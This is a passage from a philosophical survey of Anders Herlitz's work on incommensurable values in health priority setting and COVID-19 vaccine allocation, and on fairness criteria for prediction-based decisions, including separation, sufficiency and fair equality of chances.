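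This doesn't seem to show that created reasons have an advantage. Planners can't change given reasons, but they can choose which ones to use. Herlitz's own remedy from 2019 is a filter for tiebreakers, which an expert could apply without consulting anybody.

A process can also produce inconsistencies of its own. Suppose an assembly has three equally large groups, which rank three policies in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Majority voting then produces a circular ranking, because two thirds of the members prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X.

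The narrower task Herlitz suggests can help here. If the assembly votes only on a single number, such as α, and each member prefers values closer to their own favourite, the middle member's favourite beats every other value. But this is no longer guaranteed when the assembly has to set several numbers at once. The guarantee also comes from the instructions given to the assembly, not from the fact that its reasons are created.

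Herlitz's better argument for the process is that it lets different societies choose different weightings. If philosophers picked α, they would again be imposing a complete principle. But this argument is about self-government, and it would hold even if experts were just as good at avoiding inconsistency.

In *Incommensurability and democratic deliberation in bioethics* (2024), Nir Eyal, who has written other papers with Herlitz, rejects turning to democratic deliberation on health policy. He names Daniels, Chang, Martijn Boot and Herlitz as philosophers who recommend it on two main grounds, that it produces a definite decision and that it protects the policy's legitimacy by treating even the losers with respect. Eyal argues that neither ground justifies it.

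The first ground does look weak, since a coin flip would also produce a decision. Legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because a patient whose treatment was passed over for a plan that was merely no worse could reasonably want to know who chose and why. But an accountable minister who published an explanation might answer that question as well as an assembly would. Herlitz does not seem to have published a reply.

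### More discretion, more room for bias

Without collective commitments, officials choose among the remaining options. Herlitz (2022) concedes in *Cost-Effectiveness, Incompleteness, and Discrimination* that this increases the risk of discrimination. If the analysis permits either a second clinic in a city with long queues or a first clinic in a rural area, an official's prejudice or self-interest could determine the choice. Over many decisions, some groups could systematically lose.

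In *Cost-Effectiveness and the Avoidance of Discrimination in Healthcare*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2022) takes up a more familiar worry, that cost-effectiveness may conflict with avoiding discrimination against older and disabled people. Saving someone who will live 20 years in full health gives 20 QALYs. Saving someone who will live just as long with a mild disability, with each year weighted at 0.99, gives 19.8, so a QALY maximizer would always save the first person. Herlitz counts it in favour of incomplete standards that they can avoid this ranking. But a standard on which neither rescue is better still permits an official to save the non-disabled person every time, so it doesn't rule out discrimination.

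Herlitz also argues that if the true ranking of conditions has gaps, any complete measure that fills them must overvalue some conditions and undervalue others, even if we don't know which. This makes the measure inaccurate, but whether the errors affect particular social groups depends on who has the conditions.

Herlitz discusses two ways to reduce the risk. Health economists could keep a complete measure and adjust it. For example, if back pain is more common among men, and men already get more than their share of care, economists could change the weight given to back pain. But women with back pain would then lose out too. Alternatively, planners could accept an incomplete standard and give officials guidelines, which might require equal benefits across groups or forbid certain grounds for choosing. Herlitz admits that these guidelines would be hard to define and implement.

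### What should health economists measure?

In *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, Herlitz (2025) applies the same concerns to the tools economists use. Technology P extends life by 10 years and improves its quality by 0.2 for 8 years, for a total of 10 + 1.6 = 11.6 QALYs. Technology Q extends life by 8 years and improves its quality by 0.5 for 8 years, for a total of 8 + 4 = 12 QALYs. Q therefore ranks higher on QALYs, but that ranking is inaccurate if P and Q are incommensurable.

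Economists could respond by reporting the two benefits separately. They could still reject a version of Q that adds only 7 years at the same cost. They could also set separate thresholds, for instance by funding a medicine if $30,000 buys *either* one extra year of life *or* quality improvements worth 1.5 QALYs. Herlitz offers this rule only as an illustration. Oddly, planners who followed it would reject a medicine that gives 0.9 extra years and quality improvements worth 1.4 QALYs, but fund one that gives a single extra year and nothing else. To fix this, they would need to say how the two benefits combine, which is the trade-off they were trying to avoid.

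Herlitz calls the more general problem value leakage. Suppose two hospitals each choose between a scanner and a physiotherapy unit, which are incommensurable, and the scanner is $10 cheaper at the second hospital. The first buys the scanner and the second buys the unit. Each choice is justified, but if they had swapped, they would have had the same equipment between them for $10 less. A thousand such pairs of choices would waste $10,000. Herlitz compares this to a coordination problem, so central purchasing might prevent some of the loss, but only if the hospitals know about each other's choices.

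The other response is to keep using QALYs and accept that they misdescribe some values. Herlitz thinks both responses are problematic. For small, frequent purchases, the flawed measure may be the better choice because it is simple and avoids this kind of leakage. It is harder to defend when a tiny difference in the score determines which patients get treatment.

### Who is worse off, and over what period?

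Prioritarians also have to decide who the worse off are. According to lifetime QALY prioritarianism, they are the people with the fewest QALYs over their whole lives. Herlitz rejects this view in *Against lifetime QALY prioritarianism* (2018).

Suppose two patients are both 60 and will both live to 80. Eva had 40 years of full health before she fell ill and will have spent the other 40 at a health level of 0.3, for a lifetime total of 52 QALYs. Karl was born with a milder condition and will have spent all 80 years at 0.65, which also makes 52. A clinic can treat only one of them, and either would gain one QALY. The lifetime view gives them equal priority, even though Eva's health is now less than half as good as Karl's. If Eva had fallen ill a year later, her total would have been 52.7 and Karl would have had priority.

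The view gives this result because it assumes strict additivity, atomism and intertemporal separability. Together, these assumptions mean that a year at 0.3 adds the same amount to how well off Eva is, whatever the rest of her life is like and however healthy other people are. Herlitz finds this implausible and thinks prioritarians should consider how health is distributed both within a life and between people.

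A defender of the lifetime total could say that a fair health service should take into account that Karl has never had a healthy year, while Eva had forty. That seems right, but it doesn't justify using the lifetime total, since "never had a healthy year" is a fact about the pattern of Karl's life.

The claim about other people's health is more controversial. *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* (2025) argues that how severely ill someone is does not depend on how ill others are. Someone in great pain and close to death is severely ill even if everyone else is too. Herlitz could accept this about illness and still hold that being worse off depends partly on comparison with others. Even if he is wrong about that, the example of Eva and Karl counts against the lifetime total.

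The objection also applies to the need score in Herlitz's own 2023 paper, which measures shortfalls in lifetime QALYs and so treats Eva and Karl as equally needy. Herlitz uses the score as a simplified illustration and says that QALYs have significant shortcomings, but anyone applying the theory would need a different measure.

Some people are badly off only if nobody helps them, like a patient who will go blind without surgery. In *Input and output in distributive theory*, Eyal and Herlitz (2023) call the world in which the distributor does nothing the input world, and each world the distributor could bring about an output world. The distinction can change who gets treated. Suppose QALYs below a lifetime total of 40 count double, and treatment would raise one patient's total from 30 to 60 and another's from 40 to 85.

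- On an input version, the first patient is badly off without help, so all 30 extra QALYs count double. That makes 60, against 45 for the second patient.
- On an output version, only the 10 QALYs that bring the first patient up to 40 count double. That makes 20 + 20 = 40, so the second patient's 45 wins.

The input version has some appeal because people often ask for help by pointing to what will happen to them without it. Eyal and Herlitz see good reasons to take it seriously but finally reject it. The example suggests one difficulty with the input version, since it keeps giving the first patient extra weight after that patient has stopped being badly off. The output version also fits the usual understanding of prioritarianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) treats as a way of ranking outcomes.

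### COVID-19 vaccines

Planners also have to decide whether to count lives or years of life, a question Herlitz discusses in Swedish in *Liv, levnadsår och klumpning* (2025). The choice matters for vaccines because a disease that mostly kills old people can kill many, but each of them loses fewer years of life. One early proposal for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, the Fair Priority Model, would have started by minimizing the years of life lost.

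*Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines*, by Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues, criticized proposals for sharing COVID-19 vaccines in February 2021. COVAX, the main international scheme for sharing vaccines, had 182 member countries at the time. In its first phase, poor countries could vaccinate 3% of their people and rich countries up to 50%. Researchers at Vanderbilt University proposed giving vaccines to countries partly on the basis of their ability to distribute them.

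Herlitz and colleagues found three faults in the proposals and suggested a remedy for each:

- **Fairness between countries.** Claims belong to individuals, who mostly can't choose where they live. An allocation should therefore treat people alike wherever they live, and rich countries should not put their own populations first.
- **Too little attention to indirect harm.** The response to the pandemic also disrupted care for malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. An allocation should aim to reduce all the resulting death and disability, and not only what the virus causes directly.
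- **Too little help with delivery.** Pfizer's vaccine needed storage at −70°C, but only 28% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had reliable electricity. Countries needed help with production, transport and public trust as well as doses. Makers of generic drugs, with at least 80% of manufacturing capacity, should take part.

The first and third points conflict. A dose that is likely to spoil in one country but not in another will usually do more for health in the second. But Herlitz and colleagues say that nobody should get less priority because their country has poor infrastructure. Better refrigeration would ease the conflict, but it takes time to install, and doses were already arriving in early 2021.

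The hybrid theory is meant for this kind of conflict, but it relies on citizens making commitments through shared democratic institutions, and the world has no such institutions for vaccines. In *Distributing global health resources*, Hassoun and Herlitz (2019) argued for evaluating global allocations directly while leaving room for deliberation about fair procedures. Without a world electorate, anyone applying the hybrid theory's second step globally would have to specify who gets to make the commitment.

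## When is a decision based on a prediction fair to groups?

In health care, Herlitz worries that officials who are free to choose between plans may discriminate. Statistical predictions can also be unfair, even though a formula has no prejudices, because their errors can fall mostly on one group. Herlitz's published work on AI concerns fair prediction. It starts from the problem that hardly any method can pass both of two natural tests for treating groups fairly.

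### The conflict between separation and sufficiency

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Long. A teacher follows an algorithm's advice and gives each of 606 exam papers an A or a B. Half the students are Buddhist and half are Muslim. A perfect test later reveals which grade each paper deserved.

| | Deserved an A | Deserved a B | Total |
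|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhists graded A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Buddhists graded B | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Muslims graded A | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Muslims graded B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In each row, the grade is right two thirds of the time, whatever the grade or the student's religion. The method therefore satisfies sufficiency, which means that people given the same decision have the same chance of each true outcome, whatever their group.

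The method violates separation, which requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group. Of the students who deserved an A, 2 of the 102 Buddhists and 200 of the 201 Muslims got one. Of those who deserved a B, 1 of the 201 Buddhists and 100 of the 102 Muslims got an A.

The teacher can't fix this just by grading more evenly, because the groups have different base rates. About a third of the Buddhists wrote A papers, compared with about two thirds of the Muslims. Suppose a new algorithm gives an A to 80% of the papers that deserve one and 20% of those that don't, in both groups. Separation now holds, but an A is right 67% of the time for the Buddhists (about 82 correct As and 40 wrong ones) and 89% of the time for the Muslims (about 161 correct and 20 wrong).

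The general reason is a simple formula:

odds that an A is right = (share of deserving papers that get an A ÷ share of undeserving papers that get an A) × (number of deserving papers ÷ number of undeserving papers)

Separation makes the first bracket the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, the second bracket differs, and so do the odds, unless no undeserving paper gets an A and every A is therefore right in both groups. By the same reasoning, no deserving paper can get a B. So unless the grader is always wrong, both criteria can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal.

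There has been a real dispute of this kind. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Yet COMPAS satisfies calibration, a close relative of sufficiency, as Narayanan (2025) notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*

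### Three principles for methods that can't be perfect

Herlitz (2022), in *Predictive fairness*, proposes three principles that should apply to all such methods:

- **Dominance.** A method that is better on one dimension of fairness and worse on none is better overall.
- **Transparency.** Decision-makers should know about unintended differences in impact and be open about them with the people affected.
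- **Priority to the worse off.** A method that is relatively better for a worse-off group is preferable to one that is relatively better for a better-off group.

Dominance settles some choices. Suppose the teacher could buy an algorithm whose grades are right 90% of the time in both groups. About 79% of deserving Buddhists and 96% of deserving Muslims would get an A. Sufficiency would still hold and the gap in the columns would be much smaller, so the teacher should switch. But dominance doesn't settle the choice between the original algorithm and the 80/20 one, because the first does better on sufficiency and the second on separation.

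Transparency requires the teacher to tell the class that deserving Buddhists almost never get an A. Doing so would probably cause an outcry but wouldn't change anyone's grade.

Giving priority to the worse off can settle which algorithm to use once we know who is worse off. If the Buddhists are, the 80/20 algorithm is preferable. If the Muslims are, the principle seems to favour the original algorithm, which is hard to accept because that algorithm fails nearly every deserving Buddhist. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* proposes a similar principle with a limit. A model is just only if its performance for disadvantaged groups can't improve without a *disproportionate* decline for advantaged ones. Herlitz's principle could benefit from a similar limit, though someone would have to define "disproportionate".

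Dominance and priority can also conflict. Suppose the Buddhists are worse off, and one grader is perfect while a second is perfect except for giving ten undeserving Buddhists an A. The first does better on both separation and sufficiency, but the second is relatively better for the Buddhists. The teacher could apply dominance first and use priority only to choose among the remaining methods. But the tiebreaker in this two-step model can reverse a ranking from the first step, and models of that kind can violate basic contraction consistency.

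### Fair equality of chances

The three principles don't determine whether separation or sufficiency matters more. Herlitz, Loi and Heidari try to answer that question in joint work first posted in September 2019. Their answer depends on what people deserve and what benefits them.

The argument begins with a distinction between just outcomes and fair procedures. An outcome is just when people get what they deserve. "Deserve" here stands for whatever justifies inequality, such as need, effort or contribution. A court that sometimes convicts innocent people produces unjust outcomes, but it isn't unfair for that reason alone. It could still be fair if its mistakes happened to affect people born on odd dates more often, but it would be unfair if they affected a socially salient group more often. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it matters across a wide range of social contexts.

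Loi and colleagues express this with three variables:

- **J, the justifier:** how much a person deserves the benefit.
- **G, the group:** a socially salient trait, such as race or gender, that doesn't justify inequality.
- **U, the benefit:** how good or bad the result of the procedure is for the person.

A procedure satisfies fair equality of chances (FEC) if, for all groups g and g′ and every level of desert j,

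E(U|g,j) = E(U|g′,j)

E stands for the expected, or average, value. Equally deserving people must have the same expected benefit whatever their group.

In the teacher example, Loi and colleagues suggest valuing an A at 1 and a B at 0.5. If J is the grade a paper deserves, a deserving Buddhist can expect (2 × 1 + 100 × 0.5)/102 = 0.51, and a deserving Muslim (200 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/201, or almost 1, so the grading is unfair. In a similar analysis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) multiplies the gap in people's chances by the value of what is at stake, which here gives roughly 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. A large violation of separation can therefore be only a small unfairness when little depends on the decision.

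FEC is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. A lottery satisfies it, and so would giving everyone a B. In the *Abstracts* of the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), the three had made the stronger claim that a rule is fair when people enjoy fair equality of chances. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since giving everyone a B hardly seems fair to those who wrote A papers.

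It doesn't remove the worry about levelling down, which Sune Holm raised at the same workshop against a related criterion. FEC still counts an unequal method as unfair even if it makes some people in both groups better off, and nobody worse off, than giving everyone a B would. Loi and colleagues suggest exploring a version that would maximize the benefit of whichever group does worst among equally deserving people. They also accept that fairness may have to be balanced against efficiency.

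### When each criterion applies

Let D be the decision and Y the true outcome, each either 1 or 0. Separation and sufficiency then follow from FEC by substitution:

- If J = Y and U = D, the condition becomes E(D|g,y) = E(D|g′,y). The average of a variable that is always 1 or 0 is just the probability that it is 1, so people with the same true outcome must have the same chance of a positive decision. This is separation.
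- If J = D and U = Y, it becomes E(Y|g,d) = E(Y|g′,d). People given the same decision must have the same chance of a positive outcome. This is sufficiency.

The proofs in the article's appendix require the whole distribution of benefits to be the same, not only the average. The two conditions differ only when the benefit can take more than two values. For example, a sure benefit of 0.5 has the same average as a coin flip between 0 and 1, but a different distribution.

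Often neither substitution fits. A loan, for instance, helps a borrower who can repay it and may ruin one who can't, so the benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome. In such cases, FEC requires neither separation nor sufficiency.

**Cash to keep children in school.** A city predicts which children will leave school early and gives some of them money. Loi and colleagues start from the just outcome, which they assume is that all and only the children who would otherwise leave get the cash. The relevant groups are Black and white children. Since the justifier is leaving school (J = Y) and the benefit is the cash (U = D), the city should satisfy separation.

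Loi and colleagues admit that this has a counterintuitive effect. Suppose 40 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 white children would leave, and in both groups the city pays 75% of those who would leave and 25% of the rest. Then 30 of the 45 Black recipients would have left, compared with only 15 of the 35 white recipients. Children with the same need have the same chance of getting the money, but it looks as if white children get it more easily. Loi and colleagues respond that violating either criterion is somewhat counterintuitive, so the city needs a moral reason for choosing which one to violate.

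A more practical problem is that the cash may change the outcome. If it always worked, no recipient would leave school, so none of the children who left, in either group, would have received cash. The city would then pass that half of the test however unfairly it had chosen recipients. The relevant fact is who would have left *without* the money, and it belongs to what Eyal and Herlitz call the input world. Loi and colleagues mention that predictions can affect what they predict, but they don't try to solve the problem.

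A company lets amateurs drive in a Formula 1 race. After watching each client drive alone for ten hours, it either recommends that they race or warns them not to. Suppose that people who race on the company's recommendation deserve to survive, while those who ignore a warning have no comparable claim. The recommendation is now the justifier and survival is the benefit, so J = D and U = Y. FEC therefore requires sufficiency, which means that the chance of survival must be equal across groups both among recommended drivers and among those who race despite a warning.

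Loi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this moral theory ad hoc, to show that sufficiency *could* be the right criterion. The theory is loosely based on T. M. Scanlon's view that a fair warning can weaken a person's later complaint. It ignores nonfatal injuries and the fun of racing, and including the fun might lead to a different criterion. It also gives no weight to being wrongly warned, which matters a lot to a safe driver who wanted to race.

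Insurance, which they mention in a note, is a more convincing case. Customers who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whatever their group, because people who pay more are plausibly entitled to more. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), which Heidari and Loi wrote with two colleagues, gives another example, in which a model predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass an oral exam. The students benefit from passing, not from the prediction, and they are arguably responsible for the prediction because it reflects how they studied.

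Loi and colleagues say that FEC wouldn't be refuted if there were no plausible case for sufficiency, because sufficiency might just not be a requirement of fairness. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that FEC does less to reconcile the two criteria than it first appears to.

### Can everyone be ranked by desert?

For simplicity, Loi and colleagues assume that J orders all people completely, so that any two are either equally deserving or one is more deserving than the other. The assumption is surprising in a paper that Herlitz co-wrote, since he denies in much of his other work that such rankings are always available.

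They allow in principle for J to have several dimensions, but this creates a gap. Suppose need and contribution both matter, the men who apply for a benefit have more need, the women have contributed more, and neither group is determinately more deserving. No man has exactly the same J as any woman, so FEC doesn't require the men and women to be treated alike. A city could give the benefit to every man and no woman without violating FEC.

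### Objections to separation and to group fairness

Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, and Long argue against treating separation as a criterion of fairness by giving examples of fair algorithms that violate it. Loi and colleagues reply that the groups in these examples aren't socially salient. A method may be fair when it violates separation between people born on odd and even dates, but unfair when it does so between Black and white people. This reply shows that the counterexamples don't refute FEC, but not that FEC is true. Loi and colleagues support FEC itself mainly by appealing to intuition. If courts convicted 30% of innocent Black defendants and 20% of innocent white ones, most people would find it unfair even if race wasn't the cause.

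The hardest counterexample comes from *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang 2023). An algorithm makes more mistakes about young people, and one ethnic group happens to be younger than another. Suppose the algorithm misjudges 40% of the young and 10% of the old, and that 80% of the first group is young but only 20% of the second. The error rates are then 34% for the first group and 16% for the second. Beigang thinks the algorithm is not unfair to the first group. Loi and colleagues think it is unfair, provided the link between age and ethnicity is a stable feature of the society. But an older member of the first group faces the same risk of being misjudged as an older member of the second, so it isn't obvious what the older member of the first group could complain about.

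In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi make the related objection to Holm that the statistical criteria equalize only ratios within groups, not the chances of individuals. Holm argues in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) that these criteria all apply Broome's theory of fairness and differ only over what gives people a claim. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When there are too few kidneys for patients with equal claims, a lottery at least gives each of them the same chance. Most algorithms aren't lotteries, so given a person's data, the chance of an error is usually zero or one. Castro has since tried to rescue Holm's idea in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) by asking what would have happened to people in different circumstances.

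FEC avoids the objection because it compares average members of groups. The "chances" in its name are therefore not those of any actual person, which exposes it to a different objection. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) rejects group fairness altogether, though he doesn't discuss FEC. His reason is that group fairness implies that a group can be treated unfairly when none of its members is. He thinks the only criterion of procedural fairness between groups is equal predictive values, which amounts to sufficiency.

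Hinsch's main argument is about what the decision-maker knows. An airline passenger may know that he has no bomb, but the security staff don't. Separation concerns the risk of error for people who really are harmless, and the staff can't tell who those people are. They can tell whom the system has flagged, and equal predictive values concern that group.

This is a good reason for the staff to use predictive values when they decide whom to search. It is a weaker argument about fairness, because we can also assess a method once the outcomes are known, and Loi and colleagues intend FEC for this. Hinsch's worry about groups also applies to his own criterion, since predictive values are group averages too. In the grading example, the two sides may disagree less than it seems. Hinsch would say that the algorithm doesn't discriminate, but he also requires a reasonable overall error rate and would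 treat the shortage of Buddhists with As as a possible distributive injustice.

Beigang (2022) argues in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* that a prediction and the decision based on it can each be unfair in its own way. A bank, for example, first estimates the risk of default and then decides how much risk to accept. Beigang questions the simplification in FEC's two derivations, which both treat the prediction and the decision as the same thing. Loi and colleagues hold that only decisions can be fair or unfair.

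### Do real data ever fit?

Loi and colleagues concede that the conditions for separation or sufficiency may rarely hold in practice. The recorded outcome can be biased, for example when police arrest members of one group more readily for the same offence. What people deserve may not match anything in the data, and several algorithms may affect the same person. Loi and colleagues reply that it is still useful to learn that neither criterion is relevant in a given case. This is true, but it gives little help to someone who must approve or reject a system.

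Some cases come close. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes a model that selected people for checks on their benefit applications. Normally the true outcome is known only for people the model flags, but here people were also checked at random. Those checks showed that women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistakes, it also flagged women at a higher rate than men. If being honest and careful is what entitles people to be left alone, then J = Y and U = D, and the model was unfair. The impossibility result doesn't excuse this, because women didn't have a higher base rate of mistakes.

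### Is the debate about algorithms misdirected?

Narayanan thinks the whole discussion is close to a category error, because we can learn little from an algorithm's statistics about what happens to people. In his view, we should study the entire system, including the officials who use the predictions. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. This was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been.

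FEC can accommodate this example if U measures what finally happens to defendants after the judge has ruled. The example is harder to accommodate when the decision and the prediction are the same, as in both derivations.

Narayanan also points out that predicting a bad outcome is different from knowing who would benefit from help. One student may drop out of college because of poor grades and another to launch a start-up, but only the first has much use for counselling. The school case has the same weakness, since Loi and colleagues assume the cash is equally valuable to every recipient. A city might do more good by spending less on prediction and giving money to more children.

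His most basic objection is that algorithms need explicit goals in advance, but administrators often discover what they value only by choosing between concrete policies. He also thinks democratic politics, not scholars with a definition of fairness, should decide how far a company or a city goes to correct past injustice. FEC likewise needs someone to specify J before it can be applied. Herlitz has some sympathy with both points elsewhere. The 2012 thesis holds that values and decisions shape each other, and the hybrid theory leaves the weighting of health and need to citizens. A city could settle J in the same way, by holding a public debate about which children should get the cash before it commissions any predictions.
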